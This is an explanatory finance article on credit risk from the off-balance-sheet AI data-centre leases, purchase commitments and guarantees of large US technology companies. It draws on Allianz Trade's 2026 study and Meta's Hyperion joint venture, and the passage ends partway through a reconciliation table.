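# Credit risk at the big US technology companies after Allianz Trade's 2026 study of hidden AI debt

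## What the study says and the terms needed to read it

Credit risk is the chance that a borrower fails to repay, together with the loss a lender takes when that chance goes up. For years the biggest US technology companies posed almost no credit risk, because their businesses brought in more cash than they could use. Now they borrow to build data centres for artificial intelligence, and they have signed long contracts for buildings, chips, electricity and computing capacity. Accounting rules keep most of these contracts off the balance sheet until the building opens or the goods arrive. Allianz Trade's *The (A)Iceberg Beneath* (2026) studied eight of these companies and found that their long-term debt rose 86 percent in the twelve months to mid-2026. Counting the off-balance-sheet obligations as debt makes the debt burden nearly 150 percent larger on average and lowers the credit quality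 that the authors' models assign by one or two steps. The authors still consider default remote, but they worry that lenders earn too little for the growing risk.

By JPMorgan's count, reported in City AM's *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount*, AI and data-centre firms make up 14.5 percent of the bank's $10 trillion index of investment-grade bonds. Anyone with an ordinary corporate bond fund or a pension therefore probably owns some of this debt without having chosen to. Bonds are the main channel for this lending, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a note from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. The note also warns that off-balance-sheet borrowing ties insurers and private credit funds (funds that lend to companies directly) more closely to the same few companies, as Bloomberg Government's *AI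 Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026) reported.

### Who wrote the study and what it claims

Allianz Trade sells trade credit insurance. For example, if a manufacturer ships goods and gives the customer ninety days to pay, but the customer goes bust before paying, the insurer covers most of the bill. The core of this business is spotting companies that are getting weaker. Allianz Trade's *The AI boom* reports that the company has more than 1,000 analysts monitoring AI-related risk.

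The study's four authors, Ludovic Subran, Alexander Hirt, Ziqi Ye and Maximilian Bong-Maurer, work in another part of the group, Allianz Investment Management, which manages the insurer's own money. Subran is both chief investment officer and chief economist, according to the title page of Subran's *Public vs. private equity* (2026). Like other insurers, Allianz keeps much of its customers' premiums in bonds, so the people asking whether technology bonds pay enough also buy bonds. It is hard to say which way that interest might bias the study. If lenders started to demand more, Allianz would earn more on new bonds but lose on the ones it already holds. The team is not always pessimistic about AI, either. Subran, Dejean and colleagues judged the share prices of large technology companies "broadly justified" and the long-term outlook supportive in *AI capex cycle*, an earlier paper with two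 of the same authors. The study is best read as a bond investor's memo. Allianz Trade's version, dated 10 September 2026, closes with advice on position sizing, meaning how much of one kind of debt a portfolio should hold.

The eight companies are Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta (the parent of Facebook), the chip designer Nvidia, the database and cloud company Oracle, and SpaceX. Allianz Trade sees little cause for concern in their recognised debt, meaning the borrowing and lease liabilities already on their balance sheets. This debt is between 0.2 and 6.8 percent of each company's market value, and for most of the eight, the results of Allianz Trade's models are consistent with credit ratings and market prices. Its concern is the off-balance-sheet obligations. Including them turns every $100 of reported debt into nearly $250 for the average company, though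 the figure varies widely between companies.

The most quoted figure, $2.6 trillion, needs more care because sources differ on which companies it covers. ACREDIA, an Austrian credit insurer that presents the work as a joint study with Allianz Trade, gave it in a press release, APA-OTS's *KI-Ausbau lässt verdeckte Verpflichtungen großer Tech-Konzerne ... steigen* (2026). According to the release, off-balance-sheet obligations at the eight companies rose from $573 billion to about $2.6 trillion in a year, a factor of four and a half. Three days later, Johan Geeroms, Allianz Trade's risk director for the Benelux countries, issued a statement with the same two figures, but Analist.nl's *Verborgen AI-schuldenberg vergroot risico voor Nederlands pensioengeld* applies them to only five companies, leaving out Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX. The questions and answers accompanying Allianz's *The (A)iceberg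 beneath tech debt*, the parent group's version of the study, give only "more than $1 trillion" for all eight. These figures could all be true, since $2.6 trillion is more than $1 trillion, but a lender cannot do much with a figure without knowing which companies and obligations it covers.

The press releases also use stronger language than the study. ACREDIA's release speaks of the "actual" debt burden, and the headline of Allianz Trade's German release, *KI-Boom auf Pump* ("AI boom on credit"), refers to "hidden" technology debts. Neither word is quite right. Alphabet, for example, disclosed $42.6 billion of future payments on leases that had not yet commenced in a footnote to its accounts for the third quarter of 2025. Gonzales, an analyst at the rating agency Moody's, told Fortune (2026) that the companies have not dodged a liability through clever structuring; they have not yet received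 the services that would trigger it, "but they will." A promise to pay for something that has yet to arrive is a real claim on future cash, but it differs from money already borrowed and spent, and the main point open to argument is how much it differs.

### Bonds, spreads and default insurance

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The company receives money now, pays a fixed amount of interest each year, and repays the sum borrowed on a set date, called the maturity. The bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns at today's price if the company pays everything on time. Since the payments are fixed, a lower price means a higher yield.

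A credit spread is the extra yearly yield that a company's bond offers over a government bond of the same maturity. Investors quote it in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. When Meta sold $30 billion of bonds on 30 October 2025, the 30-year bond paid 98 basis points over US Treasuries and the 40-year bond paid 110, according to the business school IESE. Someone who put $1 million into the 30-year bond therefore earns $9,800 a year more than they would by lending to the US government. The extra income compensates them for 30 years of Meta's credit risk and for holding a bond that is harder to sell quickly than a Treasury. Allianz Research has put spreads in the dollar, euro and sterling credit markets at 95 to 100 basis points.

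According to the study, lenders to the eight companies earn a spread, the part of a bond's return that covers credit risk, of under 1 percent a year on five-year bonds and around 2 percent on ten-year bonds. Analist.nl presents these figures as the whole return, but they only make sense as spreads because US government bonds yield more than that.

A credit default swap, or CDS, transfers the risk of default without transferring the loan itself. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. At 50 basis points, insuring $10 million of debt costs $50,000 a year. The average fee for the study's companies rose from about 22 to about 50 basis points in a year. Dividing the fee by the share of the money a lender would lose in a default gives a rough estimate of the yearly chance of default. If that share is 60 percent, a common assumption, the estimate rose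 from just under 0.4 percent to about 0.8 percent. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers want a profit for carrying the risk, and for companies this strong that profit can be most of the fee.

### Ratings and the two measures of debt

Rating agencies sort borrowers into letter-grade categories by how likely they are to repay. Most categories have three finer steps, called notches.

| Moody's category | Notches within it | S&P equivalent | Side of the line |
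|---|---|---|---|
| Aaa | none | AAA | Investment grade |
| Aa | Aa1, Aa2, Aa3 | AA+, AA, AA- | Investment grade |
| A | A1, A2, A3 | A+, A, A- | Investment grade |
| Baa | Baa1, Baa2, Baa3 | BBB+, BBB, BBB- | Investment grade |
| Ba | Ba1, Ba2, Ba3 | BB+, BB, BB- | High yield |
| B | B1, B2, B3 | B+, B, B- | High yield |

Lower grades follow, down to default. The line between Baa3 and Ba1 matters most because many insurers and funds have rules that limit or forbid holdings below it, so a company downgraded below that line can lose many of its lenders at once.

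Allianz Trade writes that off-balance-sheet obligations lower modelled credit quality by "1-2 notches", but it uses the word "notches" carelessly. In one of its examples, Microsoft falls from Aaa to A, which is two categories and at least four notches. In another, Meta falls from Baa to Ba, which crosses the investment-grade line and is one category, but could be anything from one notch to five. Allianz Trade must mean categories, so the claimed effect is much larger than a reader who knows the rating scale would assume. However, these grades come from models that use debt and share-price data, and no agency has assigned them. A model can put Meta at Baa while the agencies rate it higher.

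Part of the gap comes from how each side measures debt. The study uses market leverage, which is debt divided by the combined market value of the company's shares and debt. Agencies rely on debt-to-EBITDA. EBITDA is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, or roughly a year's operating profit before any charge for equipment wearing out. Leaving out that charge makes a company look stronger if its chips need replacing every few years. For example, a company with $100 of debt, shares worth $900 and EBITDA of $50 has market leverage of 10 percent and debt-to-EBITDA of 2. If the share price halves, market leverage rises to about 18 percent and debt-to-EBITDA stays at 2. High share prices make the eight companies look very safe on the study's measure, and a fall in share prices would make them look worse even without new borrowing.

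Lenders look at free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital spending, to see whether a company can pay for its own construction. Neither ratio shows this. A company that generates $150 in cash from operations and spends $170 on data centres has free cash flow of minus $20, and has to cover the $20 with savings, borrowing or new shares.

### What lenders and shareholders stand to gain and lose

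The study's central argument is that shareholders and lenders have very different stakes in the same investment. In a hypothetical case, a company builds a data centre for $100, using $60 from lenders at 5 percent interest and $40 from shareholders, and owns nothing else. A year later it owes the lenders $63.

| Value of the data centre after a year | Lenders receive | Lenders' gain or loss | Shareholders keep | Shareholders' gain or loss |
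|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 (AI pays off hugely) | $63 | +$3 | $137 | +$97 |
| $110 (AI pays off modestly) | $63 | +$3 | $47 | +$7 |
| $70 (AI disappoints) | $63 | +$3 | $7 | -$33 |
| $40 (AI fails) | $40 | -$20 | $0 | -$40 |

The lenders gain at most $3, however well AI does. If government bonds yield 4 percent, the lenders could earn $2.40 of that without credit risk, so they risk losing $20 to earn an extra 60 cents. If the first and last rows were the only possible outcomes, the loan would beat a government bond on average only if the chance of failure were below about 2.6 percent. Small errors in estimating that chance matter a lot to the lenders but hardly at all to the shareholders, who could gain $97.

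The study's summary is right that shareholders capture the upside, but its claim that credit absorbs the loss is too strong. Shareholders lose first, and in the table's third row they lose most of their money while the lenders lose nothing. Unlike a lone data centre, Meta also has its advertising business and Microsoft its software, and lenders to either can usually seek repayment from the whole company. At the highest leverage in the study, 6.8 percent, the company's total value would have to fall by about 93 percent before it no longer covered the recognised debt.

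Every bond has a lopsided payoff, and lenders knew that when they bought, but the borrowers have changed since. An investor who bought a ten-year Alphabet or Meta bond in 2024 agreed to a fixed rate of interest for the company as it was then. The company has since borrowed more and signed more contracts, which the terms of highly rated companies' bonds seldom forbid. The earlier lender now shares the same borrower with many more claimants and gets no extra interest for it. Geeroms adds that payments for data centres, energy and computing power continue even if the AI revenue does not come. If AI does succeed, bondholders gain little. A spread of 50 basis points can shrink by 50 at most, and Allianz Trade finds that even AI profits that do materialise would narrow spreads only slightly.

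### Losing money without a default

A lender can lose money in two ways. The company can default, which means it misses payments and the lender gets back only part of the money. The bond can also fall in price while the company pays on time, because new buyers want a higher spread. Michael Kolb, ACREDIA's chief executive, calls this continuing revaluation the central danger for investors at present, and Allianz Trade makes the same point in its German release.

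The size of the loss depends mostly on the bond's maturity. If a bond pays 5 percent and buyers come to demand 6, a five-year bond that was worth $100 falls to about $96, a ten-year bond to about $93 and a 30-year bond to about $86. The moves so far have been much smaller. If bond spreads had risen by the same 28 basis points as the average CDS fee, a ten-year bond would have lost about 2 percent of its value. The study also tests what it calls a severe repricing, in which share prices fall 10 percent, their volatility rises ten points and debt grows by half. This adds only about 20 basis points to the modelled spread, which would take roughly 1.5 percent off the value of a ten-year bond, or less than four months' interest. Either the danger is modest or the models understate it. CDS fees have already moved by more than 20 basis points in an ordinary year, which suggests that the models understate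 the danger at least somewhat.

The effect of such a loss depends on the lender. An investor who holds the bond to maturity still receives everything the company promised. A fund that must report its value every day, or sell when clients withdraw their money, takes the loss immediately. Geeroms aimed the warning at Dutch pension funds and insurers with too much invested in US technology, and said explicitly that it was not a forecast that companies would have trouble paying. The warning is a little unusual for a trade credit insurer, whose policies cover customers' failure to pay, not falls in bond prices. The study gives a supplier waiting ninety days for Microsoft to pay an invoice very little reason to worry.

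### The order of the judgement

A lender checking the study has to start with the contracts, because every later figure depends on them. They are hard to find. Mark Habib, who covers digital infrastructure at S&P Global Ratings, said in October 2026 that the largest companies may carry more AI-related debt exposure than public information shows, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible*. The lender then has to add up the obligations without counting any twice, and decide how much of, say, a twenty-year power contract to count as debt. The resulting debt figure goes into a model of default risk. The lender compares the model's output with the agencies' ratings, which depend more on earnings and judgement than on share prices, and then with bond and CDS prices, to see whether the return to investors matches the risk.

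The last question is whether the financing can continue. A company with negative free cash flow depends on lenders to provide new money each year. If they demand much higher interest or stop lending, the company has to build less or raise the money from shareholders. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) states in its summary line that credit may determine the pace of the AI revolution. Brill is head of investment-grade credit for North America at Invesco, a large buyer of these bonds.

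## Finding the obligations that the balance sheet leaves out

Companies listed in the US file an annual report (Form 10-K) and three quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and anyone can download them for free. The obligations that the balance sheet leaves out are in the notes that follow it, under headings that vary from company to company. Annual reports used to list contractual obligations in a single table, but the SEC stopped requiring it in 2021, so a lender now has to collect the figures individually. These obligations include leases, purchase and construction commitments, supply arrangements, cloud capacity agreements and guarantees, according to the rating agency KBRA (2026).

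Even if the company has no right to cancel, most of these commitments stay off the balance sheet because it has not yet received what it agreed to pay for. Other rules apply to guarantees and separate vehicles.

| Obligation | Where to look | What brings it onto the balance sheet | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease not yet commenced | Leases note or commitments note | The landlord hands over the building | Firm, if the landlord delivers |
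| Purchase commitment | Commitments note | The goods or services arrive | Anything from cash in escrow to no minimum at all |
| Residual-value guarantee | Often the note on investments | Payment becomes probable | Binding, but only if certain things happen |
| Debt of a special-purpose vehicle | Note on investments or on "variable interest entities" | The company gains control of the vehicle | The vehicle owes it; the company owes rent and guarantees |

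### Leases not yet commenced

Under the US lease standard, Topic 842, a tenant records a lease on its balance sheet on the commencement date, when the landlord makes the property available. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) explains that a lease signed in 2026 on a hall that opens in 2029 therefore stays in the notes for three years. The one exception is that a tenant who controls the building during construction must account for it as if it were the owner.

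Meta puts the figure for leases that have not yet started in its commitments note, Microsoft and Alphabet put it under the table of future lease payments, and Amazon gives it one line in a table of commitments by year. Oracle calls these leases "additional lease commitments". Searching the document for "commence" usually finds the disclosure, which is only a sentence or two long and gives an amount, a range of start dates and a range of lease lengths. *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), Meta's note for the first quarter, gives an amount of $182.88 billion, start dates from 2026 to 2036, and lease lengths from just over one year to 30 years.

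The amount is the sum of all future rent before discounting, so it is larger than the debt that will eventually appear on the balance sheet. On the commencement date, the company discounts the rent to its present value, normally at the rate it would pay to borrow. btw.media reports that Meta signed about $68 billion of data-centre leases in July 2026, with terms of 18 to 20 years. If Meta pays that rent in equal yearly sums over 19 years and discounts it at 5 percent, the liability is about $43 billion. Meta will also record the right to use the buildings as an asset of about the same size, so the leases will make its balance sheet bigger without causing a loss.

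Once the landlord hands over the building, the rent is nearly as firm an obligation as interest on a bond. Until then, it depends on the landlord finishing the work, and Sean sees the building and its power supply as the main obstacle. Many leases let the tenant cancel if the landlord is very late. A tenant that no longer needs the space can often sublet it, but it still owes the rent if the subtenant stops paying.

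### The schedule up to 2031

Sean counts about $1.3 trillion of leases that have not yet commenced at Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle. Their start dates show roughly when the leases will be recognised as debt.

Oracle's leases come first, beginning between the second quarter of its 2027 financial year (from September 2026) and its 2029 financial year (to May 2029). The Next Web's *Five tech giants are hiding $1.65tn in AI debt* put them at $260 billion in July 2026. If the landlords deliver on time, the present value of all the rent will reach Oracle's balance sheet in under three years. Alphabet expected the roughly $58 billion of leases it had signed by the end of 2025 to begin between 2026 and 2031. Microsoft's start dates run to its 2034 financial year and Meta's to 2036, so some of the leases they have already signed will still be in the notes to their accounts at the end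 of 2031.

Outsiders cannot draw up an exact schedule, because a range of start dates does not show how much begins in each year. Meta has given narrower dates for some leases, which together make up less than a quarter of its total. The July leases begin in 2027 and 2028, and those on its Hyperion campus begin in 2029. If the starts were spread evenly, about half of Meta's leases would begin by the end of 2031. The real share is probably higher, since few landlords promise a building ten years ahead.

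The total in the notes is also a poor measure of how quickly existing commitments are starting, because it falls when a lease begins but rises when the company signs a new one. Lately the new leases have been much larger than those beginning. Meta's total rose by about $77 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the July leases account for $68 billion of that increase.

### Purchase commitments

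The next paragraph of Meta's note has a separate figure for non-cancelable contracts, mostly for other companies' cloud capacity, servers, network equipment, data centres and consumer hardware. That figure was under $240 billion in March and has almost doubled since. The June figures below are from Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*. The September lease figure is from 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing, and the September contract figure is from Rijo's *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (2026).

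| 2026 | Meta's leases not yet commenced | Meta's non-cancelable contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | $182.88 billion | $237.67 billion |
| 30 June | $278.99 billion | $349.31 billion |
| 30 September | $355.7 billion | $454.52 billion |

In accounting, an "unconditional purchase obligation" is a promise to pay for a fixed or minimum quantity at a fixed or minimum price. Topic 440 requires companies to disclose certain long contracts of this type, especially those that helped a supplier finance its plant, but it does not require them to record a liability. When chips arrive, the buyer records them as an asset and the unpaid bill as a payable, which it normally settles within months. At the end of March, Meta had $16 billion of such unpaid bills for property and equipment, up from $9.3 billion a year earlier. The customer records cloud capacity as a running expense, and it may never become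 long-term debt. But if the contract gives the customer control of particular machines, the customer must account for it as a lease.

This makes purchase commitments less like borrowing than leases are, but the cash goes out sooner. As of March, about 38 percent of Meta's total was due by the end of 2027. By September, the amount due in 2027 alone had reached $121.4 billion, according to 金融界, up from $81.7 billion three months earlier.

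Some of these commitments are much firmer than others, even within Meta's one note. For one multi-year purchase agreement, Meta has placed $5 billion in escrow, which it cannot use until it meets its obligations. Another contract obliges it to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, but the amount shrinks if the provider can sell the capacity to someone else. Meta has also signed renewable-energy contracts of three to 25 years. These have no dollar figure because they set no minimum volume, but Meta will presumably spend a good deal under them. Even a contract that Meta cannot cancel may be open to negotiation. A chipmaker with other customers waiting loses little by letting one postpone an order, but if demand falls everywhere at once, it has a strong reason to hold buyers to their contracts.

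### Guarantees

Under the general rule, Topic 460, a company that guarantees someone else's debt records the fair value of the guarantee at the start, even if it expects never to pay. A tenant's guarantee of the value of the building it rents falls under the lease standard, and the tenant records only what it will probably owe, where "probable" means well above an even chance. A tenant with a 40 percent chance of having to pay $10 billion therefore has an expected cost of $4 billion but may record nothing.

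Guarantees are also easy to miss. The largest one that Meta describes in its first-quarter report is in Note 5, on investments in private companies, while the leases and purchase contracts are in Note 8. A lender who reads only the note titled "Commitments and Contingencies" will not find this guarantee.

Some promises work like guarantees but are not called guarantees. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, gives the example of Nvidia's promise to buy, until 2032, any computing capacity that the cloud company CoreWeave cannot sell. Nvidia would have to pay when other customers were cutting back, and its own chip sales would be falling at the same time.

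### Debt in separate vehicles

A special-purpose vehicle borrows in its own name. A technology company "consolidates" the vehicle, adding its debt to the company's own accounts, only if the company meets a test in Topic 810. The test applies to a "variable interest entity", which is roughly an entity with too little equity to finance itself without further support, or whose shareholders lack normal control. A company consolidates such an entity if it has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance, and also stands to bear losses or receive gains that could be significant. A company can therefore carry a large share of the risk and leave the debt out because someone else makes the main decisions. If it later gains the power to make them, for example by buying out its partner, it adds all of the vehicle's debt to its accounts at once.

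Companies have to publish their "maximum exposure to loss" for important vehicles that they do not consolidate, so readers can search the notes for that phrase. The notes can also contain early signs of a new vehicle. In March 2026 Meta listed $1.48 billion of unfinished data-centre assets as held for sale, and expected to transfer them to a third party that would develop them with Meta. Meta's venture with the asset manager BlackRock in El Paso, Texas, is set up this way. Meta agreed to contribute land and construction work worth about $2.3 billion to the venture and to rent the finished campus from it.

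### Hyperion from start to finish

Hyperion is a data-centre campus under construction in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta began building it, then moved the project into a joint venture in October 2025 with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. The funds own 80 percent and Meta owns 20 percent. Meta puts the total development cost at about $27 billion in its report for the first quarter of 2026, and each side pays its share. The money covers the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025). The chips are apparently a separate expense.

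A vehicle called Beignet borrowed roughly $27 billion for the project, about the same amount as the construction budget. Schmedders cites an estimate by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School that the debt equals around 90 percent of the project's value, which implies total funding of about $30 billion. Most of the $3 billion or so beyond the construction budget probably covers interest due before the first rent arrives. The biggest lender was the bond manager Pimco, whose funds put in about $18 billion and had sold around half of it by late October 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the project will have $1.12 of cash for every $1 due on the debt, which is a thin margin for a loan that depends on one tenant.

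Meta will rent the whole campus from 2029. Each lease lasts four years, with options to extend it to 20 years. The first four years cost $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year. Meta can leave after that.

Lenders would be unlikely to finance a 20-year building on a four-year lease, so Meta added a residual-value guarantee. If Meta ends or does not renew a lease and certain other conditions hold, it must pay any amount by which the property's value at that time falls short of an agreed floor. The floors add up to about $28 billion and fall over time. Meta said when it announced the deal that the guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation. For example, if the floor had fallen to $25 billion when Meta left after four years, and the campus was worth only $15 billion because AI companies needed less space, Meta would owe the venture $10 billion. It would owe nothing if the campus was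 worth $30 billion.

| Part of the deal | Amount at 31 March 2026 | Treatment in Meta's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's 20 percent stake | $2.37 billion | An asset on the balance sheet |
| Rent for the first four years | $12.31 billion | In the notes until 2029 |
| Residual-value guarantee | About $28 billion, falling over time | In the notes; no liability, because Meta does not consider payment probable |
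| Meta's remaining share of the funding | About $3.3 billion | Part of the maximum exposure |
| Maximum exposure to loss | $45.99 billion | In the notes; the sum of the rows above |
| Beignet's debt | About $27 billion | Not in Meta's accounts |

The $3.3 billion is the maximum exposure minus the other amounts. It is close to the expected figure of about $3 billion, which is Meta's fifth of $27 billion ($5.4 billion) minus its current stake of $2.37 billion.

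Meta leaves Beignet's debt off its balance sheet because it says it lacks power over the decisions that matter most, which in its view are finding new tenants and selling the buildings if Meta leaves. The argument is defensible but far from obvious. Meta manages the construction and the property, it is the only tenant, and its choice to stay or leave determines whether anyone needs a new tenant. Meta could lose up to $28 billion on its guarantee, so it surely meets the condition about significant losses, and the treatment therefore depends on the judgement about power. gmt8press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026) reports that Meta's auditor, EY, singled out this treatment in the annual report, and calls it a warning. That is too strong, because US auditors use the label "critical audit matter" for judgements that were especially difficult to audit, including ones they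 accept.

The short lease would also reduce the liability Meta reports in 2029, because a tenant counts renewal periods only if it is reasonably certain to use them. At a 5 percent discount rate, four years of rent would add about $11 billion to Meta's balance sheet, while 20 years at the same rent would add about $38 billion. Meta may well stay for 20 years, since leaving would mean replacing a very large campus, but its balance sheet would show only the smaller amount.

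Lenders have more protection than the four-year lease alone would give them. Meta's rent services the debt while it stays, and the guarantee covers most of a fall in value if it leaves. S&P evidently links the debt to Meta's credit. Schmedders reports that the vehicles financing Hyperion and El Paso received a negative outlook from S&P along with Meta.

### "Shadow borrowing"

The BIS note of March 2026 called such arrangements "shadow borrowing", meaning obligations that work like debt economically but mostly stay off the company's balance sheet. Bloomberg Government names the writers as Egemen Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov, who were giving their own views and not the BIS's.

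A company that builds its own data centre pays the cost up front and may have to borrow for it. If a separate vehicle owns the data centre instead, investors pay up front and the company pays rent over many years, so the building becomes a running expense. The rent services the vehicle's debt, and the vehicle can sometimes borrow at investment-grade rates because a highly rated company has signed the lease and the guarantee. The lenders are therefore relying largely on the technology company's credit, although the vehicle is the borrower. Eren (2026) returned to the subject in October in *Building AI on credit* and found that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements now finance a rising share of AI investment.

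The reasoning applies very well to Hyperion and fairly well to an ordinary lease on a building that the landlord has financed with debt. It does not apply to an order for next year's chips, because in most cases nobody has lent the buyer anything. The BIS paper applied its term to vehicles, and the term is no longer useful if it covers every commitment in the notes.

### The comparison with Enron

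The Next Web describes these vehicles as "the trick that toppled Enron". Enron was a Texan energy trader that went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of hiding debts and losses in separate entities. Its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran several of them and made millions from their dealings with Enron. Under the rules of the time, a company could leave such an entity out of its accounts if outsiders supplied equity worth at least 3 percent of the entity's assets. One vehicle, Chewco, failed this test because Enron had backed some of the supposedly outside money. Enron also set up entities that supposedly insured it against falls in its investments, but they could pay only with Enron shares, so the insurance was worthless when Enron most needed it.

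The analyst Gil Luria, whom The Next Web also quotes, replies that Enron's crime was hiding its vehicles rather than having them. Hyperion differs from the Enron cases in the ways that matter most for fraud. Blue Owl is an independent firm, the vehicle is paying for a real building, and Meta publishes its stake, the rent, the guarantee and the most it could lose. US standard-setters also replaced the 3 percent test in 2003 because of Enron, and in 2009 they added a test of who has power over a vehicle.

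Disclosures vary in how much they explain, though. Enron mentioned its dealings with Fastow's partnerships in its notes, but in language so obscure that even professional readers could not work out what was happening. Meta's note is much clearer, but it does not give the rate at which the $28 billion floor falls or list the "other conditions" for payment, both of which a lender would want to know. Tom Selling, an accounting consultant, asks what would happen if one of these companies were weak and used the accounting treatment to prop itself up. Nothing in Meta's filing suggests that it is doing this, and its profit of $26.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 makes that unlikely.

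The Enron comparison is wrong about fraud but partly right about how the deals are designed. When a rule depends on a threshold, lawyers and bankers will design deals to avoid crossing it. Hyperion is lawful and Meta discloses it, but a lender still has to decide whether to count it as debt.

### Common reading errors

The most common mistake is to treat every commitment as debt. 金融界 reports that Meta has about $825 billion of future spending commitments, but the leases and non-cancelable contracts add up to only $810 billion. The rest matches the $14.7 billion of cloud capacity that Meta may not have to buy in full, so the total mixes rent on buildings, orders for goods and a conditional promise. The Next Web makes a similar mistake when it describes a $1.65 trillion estimate by the newspaper Nikkei as money tied up in financing vehicles. The estimate also includes ordinary data-centre leases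 and chip contracts, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Hidden Debt* (2026).

Data services can introduce errors. OpenCapital's *Unrecorded Unconditional Purchase Obligation* lists Meta's purchase obligations for the first quarter of 2026 as $182.88 billion, but that figure is for leases. A lender who relied on it could miss the actual purchase contracts, which were worth $55 billion more.

Double counting is harder to spot because each number is correct by itself. Someone who adds Beignet's $27 billion of debt, Meta's $12.31 billion of rent and the $28 billion guarantee gets $67 billion of obligations for a campus that costs $27 billion to build. Meta's rent pays Beignet's lenders, so adding the debt and the rent counts the same claim twice. The guarantee on a building pays out only if Meta leaves it, and the later rent then stops. A lender should count either Beignet's debt or Meta's own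 promises, and treat later rent and the guarantee as alternatives. Adding the $45.99 billion maximum exposure to Meta's total for leases not yet commenced is also double counting, because the Hyperion rent is almost certainly in both figures.

Dates cause a smaller version of the problem. Companies often mention contracts they signed after the quarter ended, as Meta did with the $68 billion of leases in July. btw.media warns against adding those leases to the June total, which is as of 30 June. Adding them to the September total would be worse, because that total already includes them.

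## Adding up the obligations and explaining why published totals differ

At least eleven organisations added up these obligations in 2026, and their totals run from $662 billion to more than $3.5 trillion. The totals differ mostly because the organisations count different obligations, include different companies and use different dates. They disagree very little about the contracts themselves.

### The published counts

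Moody's began by counting only leases. Its *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) found that, at the end of 2025, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle had promised $662 billion of rent on leases that had not yet begun, up from $231 billion a year earlier. The figure had passed $700 billion by 12 March, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026). In early August, Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) put it at $1.09 trillion.

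Nikkei's *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn* (Yamada, 2026) also counts contracts for chips and servers in its total for the same five companies, which includes some estimates. Its figure for Meta is about $420 billion, close to the $420.55 billion of leases and non-cancelable contracts in Meta's March accounts. Nikkei therefore probably added those two items and seems to have left out the Hyperion guarantee and Beignet's debt. It also published its total on 21 July, just before four of the five companies reported their June figures.

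Those June figures were much higher. Morgan Stanley counted $1.1 trillion of leases at the five hyperscalers, plus $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments at those five and the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). The credit news service 9fin reached $2.7 trillion for a group that includes Nvidia and SpaceX. KBRA reached $3.2 trillion by including the most that each company might have to pay on its guarantees. The data service MacroMicro reports that the Wall Street Journal found more than $3 trillion at nine companies. MacroMicro's own total is above $3.5 trillion, partly because it counts strategic investments in AI start-ups.

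In September, Moody's published a wider count. *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (All-Weather Media, 2026) puts it at about $2.8 trillion for the five hyperscalers, up from $350 billion in 2023. This includes $1.57 trillion in purchase commitments, more than $1 trillion in leases and $137 billion in guarantees. In November, the US Federal Reserve published a total of more than $3 trillion, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Fed's total includes take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays whether or not it takes the goods.

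| Published in 2026 | Counted by | Companies | Obligations included | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Moody's | Five hyperscalers | Leases not yet commenced, end of 2025 | $662 billion |
| July | Nikkei | Five hyperscalers | Leases, chip and server contracts | $1.65 trillion |
| August | Reuters | Five hyperscalers | Leases not yet commenced | $1.09 trillion |
| August | Wall Street Journal | Nine, including AMD and SpaceX | Off-balance-sheet commitments | Over $3 trillion |
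| August | 9fin | Group including the five, Nvidia and SpaceX | Leases and purchase commitments | $2.7 trillion |
| August | KBRA | The five, Nvidia and Broadcom | Leases, purchases, other contracts and maximum guarantees | $3.2 trillion |
| August | Morgan Stanley | The five, with Nvidia and Broadcom for purchases only | Leases and purchase commitments | About $2.8 trillion |
| September | Allianz | Five or eight, depending on the release | Leases and long-term purchase contracts | About $2.6 trillion |
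| September | Moody's | Five hyperscalers | Leases, purchase commitments and guarantees | About $2.8 trillion |
| November | Federal Reserve | The five, Nvidia and Broadcom | Leases, take-or-pay contracts and residual-value guarantees | Over $3 trillion |

In *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can’t last forever*, Ma (2026) cites $1.2 trillion from a mid-2026 Moody's report, including more than $820 billion for data centres under construction, and describes the whole amount as off-balance-sheet. It looks more like all future rent, including rent on buildings already in use, because Moody's February report has the same split, with $662 billion of the $969 billion total rent on leases not yet commenced. If so, around $380 billion of the $1.2 trillion is for leases that the companies already recognise as debt.

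### From $1 trillion to $3 trillion

Moody's September count can be used to reconcile the smallest of the recent totals with the larger ones. Subtracting the purchase commitments and guarantees from $2.8 trillion leaves about $1.09 trillion of leases, which matches the Reuters figure.

| Obligation added | Amount | Running total | Published total it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet commenced at the five hyperscalers | $1.09 trillion | $1.09 trillion | Reuters, $1.09 trillion |
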